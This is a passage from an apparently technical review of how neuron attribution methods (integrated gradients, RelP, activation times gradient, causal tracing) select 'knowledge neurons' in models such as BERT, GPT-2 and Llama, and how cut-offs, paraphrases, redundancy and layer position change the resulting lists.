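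The negative correlations for BERT are strange because, for small shifts, the slope of the output is the gradient. Zhao and colleagues use this fact themselves to explain why neurons behave linearly. Perhaps their shifts moved activations away from zero instead of always upward, which would reverse the sign for every neuron with a negative activation. Most activations in BERT-base are probably slightly negative, since an earlier report by the same team, *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), gives their mean as −0.04. NeurGrad's sign factor would then undo the reversal. (The earlier report prints the formula with an extra minus sign, which the later version drops.) If this is right, NeurGrad is the plain gradient under a different sign convention, and its main result is that one gradient predicts small changes very well.

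The slope measures the effect per unit of activation, while IG from zero measures the effect of raising the activation from zero to its actual value, so IG's lower correlation does not mean that it is inaccurate. Suppose one neuron has a slope of 0.5 and an activation of 0.01, and another has a slope of 0.05 and an activation of 2. The first ranks higher by slope, but if the output is linear, their IG scores are 0.005 and 0.1, so the second ranks higher by IG.

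Zhao and colleagues also took the top 1, 4 or 16 neurons under each score and shifted their activations by up to 1 in the helpful direction. Shifting NeurGrad's neurons raised the answer's probability most. But this test favors scores that measure slope, since every neuron moves by the same amount. NeurGrad's list could also include neurons that help when their activation falls, which are about half of all neurons, while the IG and log-probability lists included only neurons with positive scores. Ranking neurons by the absolute value of IG would remove this second disadvantage for IG.

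### How RelP replaces the integral

RelP, short for relevance patching, gets its score from one forward and one backward pass. Arora and colleagues, who developed it at the same time as another team, were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. They run the model normally but compute the gradient as if its nonlinear steps were multiplications by constants:

- When the model rescales the hidden state, RelP treats the scaling factor as fixed.
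- Llama's MLPs use SiLU, a relative of gelu defined as $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1. RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as fixed.
- In attention, RelP treats the weights given to each position as fixed.

The constants come from the prompt itself, so the model's output on that prompt stays the same. The score of a neuron with activation $v$ is

$$\mathrm{RelP}_v = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

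Here $\Delta v$ is the difference between the neuron's activation and its reference point, and $m_{\text{frozen}}$ is the output of the simplified model.

Llama's MLPs also multiply two signals that both depend on the hidden state, so input times gradient would count their product twice. For example, $(2x)(3x) = 6x^2$ equals 6 at $x = 1$, but its gradient there is 12, so input times gradient gives twice the output. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores then satisfy the completeness axiom for a reference point of zero, with no integral to approximate.

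The earlier two-neuron example, $F = \min(1, a + b)$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.6$, helps show why this works even where the plain gradient is zero. If we likewise treat the output as $a + b$ times a frozen constant, that constant is $1/1.6 = 0.625$. The scores are then 0.625 and 0.375, the same as those from joint IG from zero. The two methods agree for any function $f$ of a sum $s$ with $f(0) = 0$, because the average gradient between 0 and $s$ is $f(s)/s$, which is also the frozen constant.

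Starting from the typical values (0.9, 0), the frozen model scores $a$ at $0.1 \times 0.625 = 0.0625$ and $b$ at 0.375. Joint IG gave 0.014 and 0.086. The ratio of $a$'s score to $b$'s is the same, so both methods keep only $b$. But the frozen scores add up to 0.4375, while the output changes by 0.1, so completeness does not carry over to other reference points.

In a deep model, the methods can also rank neurons differently. RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so its scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing attention in later layers. IG can count such an effect, for example when a neuron matters because it makes a later layer attend to "Ireland" instead of another word.

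### RelP and IG on the same tasks

Arora and colleagues compared the two scores on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence patterns, ranging from "The parents" to "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, they averaged the scores over 300 pairs of prompts, kept the top-scoring units and tested them on 40 new pairs.

The selected units form a circuit. If $m(C)$ is the model's preference for the right verb form when every unit outside the circuit $C$ has its average activation, then

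$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with all units ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. Circuit completeness uses the same formula after ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, and should be 0. (It is unrelated to the completeness axiom.) The second test matters because a circuit can be enough for the task even though the rest of the model could also do it.

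RelP was nearly perfect on both measures with about 200 MLP neurons, less than 0.05% of the total. (A neuron selected at two token positions counts twice.) It beat 10-step IG in almost all settings, including those with zero as the reference point. The main exception was features that a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, had learned to extract from the hidden state.

The choice of unit mattered more than the choice of score, since the 100-fold difference between MLP neurons and MLP outputs appeared with IG alone. The experiment did not include activation multiplied by the plain gradient, so its results cannot separate the part of RelP's advantage that comes from freezing the nonlinearities from the part that comes from avoiding IG's numerical error.

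They did test a plain gradient on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which concerns much larger components, namely whole attention heads and whole MLPs. The methods in the table score the connections between these components. Attribution patching multiplies a single gradient by the difference in activation between two prompts. The error is how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

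| Task | RelP | Attribution patching | IG-inputs | IG-activations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which name completes the sentence | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
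| Average | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark, but it essentially tied with attribution patching, even though they report the best of several RelP variants. Attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, did at least as well as IG when the methods scored connections between components, as in Dhawan's fly network. IG did better when they scored the components themselves, with an average error of 0.41 compared with 0.45 for attribution patching.

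Arora and colleagues also used RelP on questions much like the Irish one, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, generally in the expected way. A single neuron from layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of their 50 questions.

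### Activation times gradient at scale

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared eight simpler scores on Llama 3.1 8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For each prompt, they took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer at the last token. They then looked for groups of neurons that kept appearing together across a million prompts.

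A group of neurons explains a prompt if removing the group changes the prediction a lot, but keeping it and removing most other MLP neurons in the same layers hardly changes the prediction. For each score, the table gives the share of about 850,000 prompts explained by at least one of up to 10,000 groups.

| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
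| Standardized activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of value vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

The scores without a gradient did slightly worse than groups with randomly shuffled members. The gradient alone did much better, and multiplying it by the activation did better still, as might be expected in a test that sets neurons to zero and so removes their whole activation. In Zhao and colleagues' test, which changed every neuron by the same amount, the gradient alone did better. These results don't show which score is better in general.

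All gradient-based scores here use absolute values, so they also pick up neurons that work against the prediction. Integrated gradients was not among the eight scores. The coverage figures are better evidence of how well a score finds reusable groups of neurons than of how well it finds the neurons for one fact.

### Lists that barely beat random choice

Not every list of neurons did well. In *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) tested three small models that they had fine-tuned as classifiers for fact-checking, logical inference and commonsense questions. One list came from applying Dai and colleagues' IG score to the test prompt. For two others, they found the training examples that most influenced the prediction, then used the same IG score to pick the top neuron for each example. These two lists therefore share the first list's neuron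 score but start from different text.

When they zeroed 100 neurons from the lists based on training examples, the share of unchanged predictions was usually within one percentage point of the share for 100 random neurons. They describe the IG list for the test prompt as only slightly better, but its effect varied widely by model and task. On fact-checking, zeroing it changed about 32% of predictions in OPT-125m and 31% in BLOOM-560m, compared with 0.2% or less for random neurons. On logical inference, zeroing it changed about 5% in the same two models. In the other five of the nine combinations of model and task, the list was practically no better than random choice.

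They also kept one neuron active and suppressed the rest. Between 65% and 89% of predictions stayed the same even when the remaining neuron was chosen at random, so this test could hardly distinguish good lists of neurons from bad ones. They attribute the result to the attention layers, which were intact. The task may be another reason, since a choice among a few labels is easier to preserve than a specific word such as "Dublin".

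### How much the lists overlap

Few studies count the neurons that different scores have in common, and most of the comparisons above measure performance instead. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein report that most neurons in their lists from training examples also appear in the IG list for the test prompt, which contains many others. But IG produced both, so the overlap is evidence that the texts are similar, not that different scores agree.

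Shilov and colleagues tested whether activation times gradient selects the same MLP neurons as a very different method. Another team had found 28 arithmetic neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B by first learning which directions in the model carry the arithmetic, then selecting neurons whose output aligns with them. The 40 neurons in that layer with the highest activation-times-gradient scores included 17 of the 28 for addition, 20 of 26 for questions about hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays.

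A random 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would include 0.08 of the 28 on average, so the agreement is far beyond chance. But for addition, the 40 neurons left out 11 of the 28 known ones and included 23 that were not among them. Shilov and colleagues also fixed the layer in advance, so the two methods might still select different layers.

Probing methods rank units by how well they reveal a property of the text, such as grammatical number, rather than by their effect on the output. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared the top 10 to 50 units that different methods selected in BERT. Some pairs of methods shared up to 64% or 66% of these units, others shared at most about 30%, and one method had no substantial overlap with any other.

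*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) compares the top 100 of 768 hidden-state coordinates under three rankings. In every setting, the three lists shared more coordinates than the 1.7 expected by chance. The paper reports results for layers 2 and 7, but it used multilingual models and probing scores, so it does not answer the questions left open by Bolukbasi and colleagues' informal look at BERT.

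These figures suggest that reasonable methods often agree on some of the most important units, but not on a complete list. Work by Shilov and colleagues helps explain why different lists can perform equally well. They found six neurons, in six different layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They zeroed nearly all other MLP neurons in those layers, tried every subset of the six, and measured the change in the prediction by KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same.

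The divergence was 4.56 with none of the six neurons kept and 0.06 with all six. Keeping only the two from layers 5 and 12 reduced it to about 0.2. It also stayed below 0.5 with at least two other pairs, each of which included the neuron from layer 14 and neither of those two. Two attribution methods could therefore select entirely different neurons and still get similar results.

The same group is also a real example of the redundancy that makes one-at-a-time ablation misleading, because removing any one of the six left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07.

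## How cut-offs and paraphrased prompts turn scores into a list

To turn BERT-base's 36,864 scores on a prompt into a list of "the neurons for Dublin", a researcher has to choose a cut-off score and decide what to do when two wordings of the same fact give different neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that circuits, too, depend on the selection procedure and its thresholds as well as on the model.

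### Two cut-offs

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt. They then keep only the neurons that pass this cut-off on more than a certain share of the prompts for a fact. They set this share separately for each relation, such as "capital of". They start at 70% and raise or lower it by 5 percentage points at a time until the relation's facts have between two and five neurons on average.

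The average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore reflects the range the procedure was tuned to, which ruled out an average of 1 or 50. It doesn't measure how many neurons BERT uses for a fact. Raw activation, tuned to the same range, gave lists of about the same length, even though the neurons it selected hardly affected the answer.

Lists are longer without the second cut-off. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen and colleagues kept every neuron in Gemma 2 that passed a per-prompt cut-off, and a single fact could have 20 or more. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied Dai and colleagues' score to GPT-J and found an average of 15.3 neurons per prompt. Neither study used BERT, so the second cut-off may not explain the whole difference.

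The first cut-off is relative to the top score, so at least one neuron passes whenever any score is positive, even on a prompt where BERT gives the right answer almost no chance and all the scores are tiny. One very high score can also exclude other neurons. A neuron that scores 0.09 passes when the top score is 0.40 and the cut-off is 0.08, but fails when the top score is 0.50 and the cut-off is 0.10.

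### An example with five neurons

Suppose we score five neurons, A to E, on four wordings of the fact about Ireland's capital. Each invented score below is a fraction of the highest score for that wording, so we can compare it directly with the cut-off of 0.2.

| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
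| C | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

With four prompts, "more than 70%" means at least three. A passes on all four and B on three, so the list is A and B. Other settings give other lists:

| Cut-off on each prompt | More than 45% (two prompts) | More than 70% (three prompts) | More than 75% (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|
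| 0.15 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C | A, C |
| 0.20 | A, B, D, E | A, B | A |
| 0.30 | A, D, E | A | A |

Only neuron A is on every list. C's score varies least across the wordings, but C drops off the list when the first cut-off rises from 0.15 to 0.20. D's average score is twice B's, yet the standard settings keep B and drop D because D scores high on two wordings and very low on the others.

Ireland's list can also change because of other countries. If the other facts about capitals have so few shared neurons that the average for the relation is below two, the procedure lowers the required share. Ireland's list stays the same at 65%, 60%, 55% and 50%, since each still requires three prompts out of four. At 45%, D and E join the list, although Ireland's scores have not changed.

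### What paraphrases should have in common

The second cut-off is meant to remove false positives. Dai and colleagues expect some neurons that pass the first cut-off on a prompt to express information other than the fact, such as grammar or particular words. They assume that all wordings of a fact share its true knowledge neurons, and that sufficiently varied wordings do not share the false positives.

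Both parts of this assumption can be wrong. Different prompts for the same fact share more than the fact itself. For example, prompts about Ireland's capital all call for a city name, so a neuron that promotes city names in general could score above the cut-off on every one, however much the wording varies.

The small test on GPT-2 in *Darkness Visible* found many neurons that would survive such a filter for the wrong reason. Its author, Peter Balogh, had already singled out 27 neurons in the last layer that seemed to have general roles, such as promoting function words or detecting the ends of paragraphs. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt came from this group, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance, even though the prompts had answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Comparing different facts can expose such neurons, but comparing paraphrases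 cannot, because neurons that score highly for unrelated facts will probably also score highly for several wordings of one fact.

The other half of the assumption fails if the model uses different neurons to produce "Dublin" depending on the prompt's wording. The filter would then discard neurons that do matter.

### Testing the assumption

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether wordings of a fact share neurons in GPT-2, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They used 27,610 PARAREL facts from 36 relations. For each wording, they made a separate list of neurons with a per-prompt cut-off, and then computed a consistency score for the fact:

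$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons on more than one list}}{\text{number of neurons on any list}}$$

They called a fact inconsistent if this score was below 0.1. They also tried using Otsu's method, a standard algorithm, to choose a cut-off that separates the facts into two groups. To check that the result did not depend on one attribution method, they repeated the analysis with two other versions of integrated gradients. The last column below gives the average over all facts, which follows from the group averages they report.

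| Model | Inconsistent at 0.1 | Inconsistent at 0.1 with all three methods | Inconsistent at Otsu's cut-off | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 59% (at 0.146) | 0.13 |
| Llama2-7B | 60% | 55% | 79% (at 0.170) | 0.11 |
| Llama3-8B | 84% | 77% | 77% (at 0.080) | 0.05 |

The three methods largely agree on which facts are inconsistent, so random error in one of them is unlikely to be the main cause. But the share of facts classed as inconsistent depends on the cut-off. For GPT-2, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.146 adds 15 percentage points to that share. Chen and colleagues found some inconsistent facts at every cut-off they tried, from 0.04 to 0.80. This supports the claim that such facts exist, but not any particular figure for how common they are. The averages are more informative because they don't need a cut-off to separate consistent facts from inconsistent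 ones, and they are low. In Llama3-8B, about 95% of the neurons listed for a typical fact appear for only one wording.

A fact can have a low score and still have a stable set of neurons. Suppose that nine wordings each have 15 neurons, of which four are shared by all nine wordings and 11 appear for that wording only. Dai and colleagues expected this pattern before the second cut-off. The score is 4/(4 + 9 × 11), or 0.04, so the fact counts as inconsistent even though four neurons appear every time. With only two wordings, the score would be 4/(4 + 2 × 11), or 0.15, and the fact would count as consistent. The number of wordings varies a lot between PARAREL relations, so their scores are hard to compare.

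Huang and colleagues' results fit this picture of a partly stable list. They took 1,000 facts, had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt four times, and compared the neurons for the five wordings in pairs. They report the overlap as 37.3% in the description of the experiment but as 27.5% in the introduction. If overlap means the share of one wording's neurons that also appear for the other, two wordings have about four to six neurons in common. Huang and colleagues conclude that individual facts cannot be localized. The overlap is too low for a prompt's full list to be "the neurons for the fact", but far higher than chance in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

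### Do one wording's neurons matter for the others?

An editing experiment in *Knowledge Localization* provides better evidence than the overlap. Chen and colleagues set the weights of selected neurons to zero and checked whether the model still answered correctly. If a stable core of neurons produced the answer for every wording, zeroing the neurons found for one wording would also impair the model's answers to the others.

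In each cell, the first number is the erasure's success rate on other wordings of the fact. The second is the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Neurons erased | Facts | GPT-2 | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | Consistent | 47%, +2% | 34%, +1% | 30%, +4% |
| Those for one wording | Inconsistent | 9%, +6% | 11%, +3% | 4%, +5% |
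| Those for any wording | Inconsistent | 60%, +202% | 45%, +150% | 40%, +105% |
| High and steady across wordings | Inconsistent | 40%, +10% | 35%, +6% | 30%, +9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found for one wording rarely affected the other wordings, although it worked about as well on that wording as it did for consistent facts. So harmless extra neurons on each list don't fully explain the low consistency scores. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings at once did affect the other wordings, but it severely damaged the model.

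Chen and colleagues propose replacing the idea that a fact has its own neurons with query localization, in which neurons are tied to the query, meaning the particular wording, and the attention layers select which neurons become active. To test the role of attention, they weakened the strongest attention connections. Some effect is unsurprising, since only attention moves information between positions, but this one was concentrated on the query's own neurons. Their activations fell considerably, while those of neurons found for other wordings hardly changed.

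The last row of the table suggests that query localization is overstated if it means that different wordings share nothing important. For this row, Chen and colleagues scored each neuron across all wordings as 0.7 times its average minus 0.3 times its standard deviation, and kept those above 0.3 times the maximum. These neurons affected other wordings far more than neurons chosen from a single wording did, with little damage to the model. Even facts that they classify as inconsistent therefore seem to have some neurons that matter for several wordings, which the per-prompt lists were poor at finding.

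This scoring is also an alternative to Dai and colleagues' second cut-off. In the five-neuron example, it would keep A and D instead of A and B, because it depends on how high a neuron scores as well as how often it passes.

Circuit researchers also disagree about what differences between lists mean. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for the connections that let the models copy a token from earlier in a text. The circuits they found differed between rare and common tokens, and also between repeated searches with equally common tokens. But the circuits worked almost interchangeably. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most token groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

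By contrast, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that prompts built on different templates tend to activate different circuits. The two results are compatible, since changing the tokens in a fixed task is a smaller change than rewriting the sentence. Both studies concern larger components than single neurons, but Bayat Makou and colleagues' remedy also applies to neurons. They propose testing each list on the other's prompts before concluding that the two lists reflect different mechanisms. The editing experiment included this test for facts, and the neurons usually failed to transfer.

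### Several sets for one fact

Lists can also differ because a model has more than one way to produce the answer. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) call neurons that can stand in for each other degenerate knowledge neurons. In their example, a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 hardly changes the probability of the right answer, and neither does suppressing neurons 3, 4 and 5, but suppressing all five makes it drop sharply. They infer that both sets store the fact, although the experiment shows only that the model needs at least one of the sets to answer.

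Degenerate sets are not necessarily superfluous, because each may also contribute to facts that the other does not support. Deleting one could therefore impair the model's recall of those facts.

Finding such sets is difficult because the number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron, so Chen and colleagues looked only for pairs. They started with the neurons that integrated gradients had selected, kept those whose individual removal had little effect, and tested these two at a time. They report finding such pairs in multilingual models and in the ordinary BERT and GPT-2. But this search cannot find a substitute that integrated gradients missed, and testing every pair of MLP neurons in BERT-base at one position would take about 680 million runs per prompt.

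Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, allowed sets of any size. They grouped a fact's knowledge neurons by how strongly they were connected, then kept the groups that persisted over a wide range of settings and could support the answer on their own. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by an average of 9.3%, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%.

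Suppressing every group removes more neurons than suppressing some of them, but this cannot explain the whole difference. For facts with two groups, suppressing one lowered the probability by 7.9% and suppressing both lowered it by 53%. If the effects were additive, suppressing one group would cause about half of the total drop. The small effect of partial suppression is less surprising, since the selection favors groups that can support the answer alone. In the same comparison, suppressing both neurons of a pair found by the earlier method lowered the probability by only 0.9%, so those pairs did not meet the definition of degenerate neurons in this test.

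### Why a ranking of single neurons can miss them

Engineers call a combination like the earlier $F = \min(1, a + b)$ an OR gate. When both activations are 1, removing either neuron alone doesn't change $F$. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that none of three circuit-discovery methods found both inputs when tested on a small transformer that computes the same function, written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$.

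Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, a different team, compare the OR gate with two other ways of combining signals. An AND gate needs both inputs, and an adder sums their contributions. They also distinguish removing a component from a normal run and restoring it in a run where the components have been disrupted. With two neurons whose activations are both 1, the scores of each neuron are:

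| Combination | Output | Remove one neuron | Restore one neuron | Joint integrated gradients from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | $\min(1, a + b)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Adder | $(a + b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removal misses the OR gate and restoration misses the AND gate. Using both can distinguish all three cases, and Chen, Yang and colleagues base their proposed method on this. Joint integrated gradients gives every neuron some credit but makes the three cases look identical.

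The cut-off can also remove neurons that can substitute for one another. If ten such neurons in a layer are all active and any one would be enough for an output of 1, each scores only 0.1. If an unrelated neuron scores 0.6 on the same prompt, a cut-off of 0.2 times the maximum is 0.12, and all ten drop out. The joint path does not help much either if the substitutes are in different layers, as Shilov and colleagues' six neurons for "an" were, because it varies one layer at a time while the substitutes in the other layers keep supplying the answer.

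If half of a fact's paraphrased prompts activate one set of neurons and the other half activate another, neither set is active on the 70% of prompts needed to meet the cut-off. The final list then includes neither set, even though each is enough to produce the answer when it is active.

### What a perfect score would leave open

If a score gave the exact effect of each neuron on the answer, some of the differences between the lists from different prompts would disappear, because numerical error could no longer push a neuron over the cut-off for one wording and under it for another. Circuit research gives some indication of how much this might help. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that a more accurate method substantially reduced the differences between circuits found with different samples of the same kind of prompt. The paper attributes the differences between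 templates to the model itself, so a better score would measure those more accurately but not remove them.

Even if each neuron's effect were measured exactly, researchers would still have to choose the length of the list. The effects would range from large to tiny, usually without a gap that marks where the fact's neurons end. General-purpose neurons would still pass the cut-off on every paraphrase, because they do affect the answer. Showing that either of two sets of neurons is enough on its own would require measurements on groups of neurons, however accurate the individual scores were.

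## Why the layer and the token position change which neurons appear

The layers and token positions that researchers examine also affect what they find. Dai and colleagues report that most knowledge neurons in BERT are in the topmost layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that GPT models depend most on middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the fact's subject. In "The capital of Ireland is ___", that token is "Ireland", not the blank. These results may not conflict, because the two teams examined different positions, made different interventions and measured different things.

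### The upper layers of BERT

Dai and colleagues' layer profile is the share of all selected neurons found in each of BERT-base's 12 layers. For Ireland's capital, they list neuron 2141 in layer 9 and neuron 1122 in layer 10. Their two other examples, a footballer's birthplace and Kuwait's continent, together have one neuron in layer 6, two in layer 9, three in layer 10 and one in layer 11.

The paper does not state whether its layer numbers start at 0 or 1. If they start at 0, the neuron in layer 6 is in what Bolukbasi and colleagues would call layer 7, one of the two layers they checked informally.

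### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues did not score individual neurons. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word vectors of the subject, which usually spoils the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one clean internal value back, then let the rest of the model run from there.

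The effect of a restored value is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second.

They ran this test on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model has 48 layers, numbered from 0. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% in the clean run to 8.5% in the corrupted run, a drop of about 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of this drop each restoration recovered.

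| Restored value | Position | Layer | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last subject token | Centered on 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last subject token | Best position | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last token of the prompt | Centered on 32 | About 8 |

Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time because restoring the MLP output of a single layer generally had a negligible effect. The MLP peak therefore covers layers 13 to 22. Each layer has 6,400 MLP neurons, so the peak involves 64,000 neurons at one token position, whereas one of Dai and colleagues' lists contains about four.

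The size of the window also affects where the peak appears. With layers numbered from 1, a ten-layer window centered on layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10, but one centered on layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that smaller windows moved the peaks of many facts toward the first and last layers.

To test whether the MLPs matter, Meng and colleagues restored a clean hidden state but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Hidden states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. A clean early state therefore seems to help mainly because later MLPs process it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this difference between layers.

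"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that middle-layer MLPs add stored information about the subject at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. But the last subject token is not always the important one. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the model's prediction of the company's location depended on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric".

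### What a search at the blank leaves out

BERT splits "The capital of Ireland is ___." into nine tokens, counting the period and the markers at both ends. Each position has 36,864 MLP neurons, so the prompt produces 331,776 neuron activations. Dai and colleagues score only the 36,864 at the blank. If an MLP at "Ireland" retrieves the name of the capital and attention then carries it to the blank, their method does not score the activations that retrieved it.

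Suppose neuron E in layer 5 responds at "Ireland" and adds 2 to a signal for "Dublin". Attention in layer 8 copies the signal to the blank, where it raises Dublin's logit by 2. Neuron L in layer 10 responds to the copied signal and raises the logit by another 3.

| Neuron set to zero | Position | Fall in Dublin's logit |
|---|---|---|
| E, layer 5 | "Ireland" | 5 |
| L, layer 10 | The blank | 3 |

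Setting E to zero removes both its own contribution and L's, because L no longer has a signal to respond to. But a search at the blank finds only L, which would suggest that the fact depends on layer 10, and a search at "Ireland" finds only E, even though both searches measure their neuron's effect correctly.

The architecture also favors different layers at the two positions. In each block, attention comes before the MLP, so an MLP neuron at "Ireland" in the last layer cannot affect the blank, and its score is exactly zero. A neuron one layer below can affect the blank only through the last layer's attention. Effects at the subject must therefore fall to zero by the last layer, however the model stores facts.

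At the blank, BERT starts with a vector for the mask token and its position, which contains nothing about Ireland. Attention can bring in some information as early as the first layer, but anything that MLPs compute at "Ireland" over several layers arrives later. We therefore expect neurons specific to a fact to appear in later layers at the blank than at the subject.

Meng and colleagues also found a late site with strong effects, in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, where GPT produces its answer. They called these effects unsurprising. That token corresponds to BERT's blank, so the two studies partly agree. But attention mattered more than the MLPs at GPT-2 XL's late site. Dai and colleagues scored only MLP neurons, so their profile cannot show how much attention in BERT's upper layers contributes.

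### Noise on the subject and neurons set to zero

The two methods could give different results even at the same position. For example, a neuron at the end of the prompt may respond to "capital of" and promote city names in general. Adding noise to "Ireland" hardly changes its activation, so restoring the clean value has almost no effect. The neuron therefore scores low in causal tracing, but integrated gradients with a zero baseline counts everything it contributes to "Dublin".

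Causal tracing is therefore more like starting the integration path from "The capital of France is ___" than from zero. It picks out activity that depends on the subject. In a GPT model, it also finds exactly zero effect at every token before the subject, because attention cannot carry the noise back to earlier tokens, even though the words "The capital of" may be essential to the answer.

Restoring and removing also give different results when components can substitute for each other, as in the earlier OR gate example. If several middle-layer MLPs could each supply "Dublin" on its own, restoring one would be enough. In GPT-2 XL, restoring one was rarely enough, which suggests that several layers build up the information together.

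### How later layers change the effect of early neurons

A neuron in the last layer at the blank adds to the hidden state from which BERT computes its answer. Only rescaling and the output step come after it. A neuron in layer 2 affects the answer directly, through what it adds to the hidden state, and indirectly, by changing what later attention and MLP layers compute, which can reduce or increase its effect.

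Suppose an early neuron contributes 2 to Dublin's logit, and a later one makes up three quarters of any shortfall. Setting the early neuron to zero removes 2, the later neuron adds back 1.5, and the logit falls by only 0.5. If a last-layer neuron contributes the same 2, no later neuron can compensate for its removal, so setting it to zero lowers the logit by the full 2. The last-layer neuron looks four times as important as the early one, even though both contributed equally in the normal run.

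Integrated gradients has the same problem. When the path changes one neuron at a time, a neuron's score equals the effect of ablating it, including the resulting changes in later layers. The gradients also pass through those layers when the path changes neurons jointly.

Compensation is a plausible reason for low scores in early layers, but neither study measured how much of it occurs in BERT. Later layers can also amplify the effects of earlier ones. In Meng and colleagues' freezing test, later MLPs strengthened the effect of an early hidden state, and Yu and Ananiadou's shallow query neurons work by activating neurons in higher layers.

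A similar freezing test could separate the two cases. It would set an early neuron to zero twice, once letting later layers respond and once holding their attention and MLP outputs at their original values. If the answer degrades more when the later layers are frozen, they were compensating, and if it degrades less, they were passing on or amplifying the neuron's contribution. The test would also distinguish compensation from redundancy, in which another neuron was already supplying the answer and does not change its activation.

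### One cut-off for all the layers

Dai and colleagues apply one cut-off to the whole network, even though the joint paths in their code give each layer's scores a different total. A layer can therefore contribute a lot without having any selected neurons. Suppose the scores in layer 10 total 0.60, with a top score of 0.30, while those in layer 4 total 0.30, spread evenly over 100 neurons. Each neuron in layer 4 scores 0.003, far below the cut-off of 0.06, so the layer has no knowledge neurons despite having half the total effect of layer 10. Counting the selected neurons in each layer shows where high individual scores are, which may differ from where most of the contribution is.

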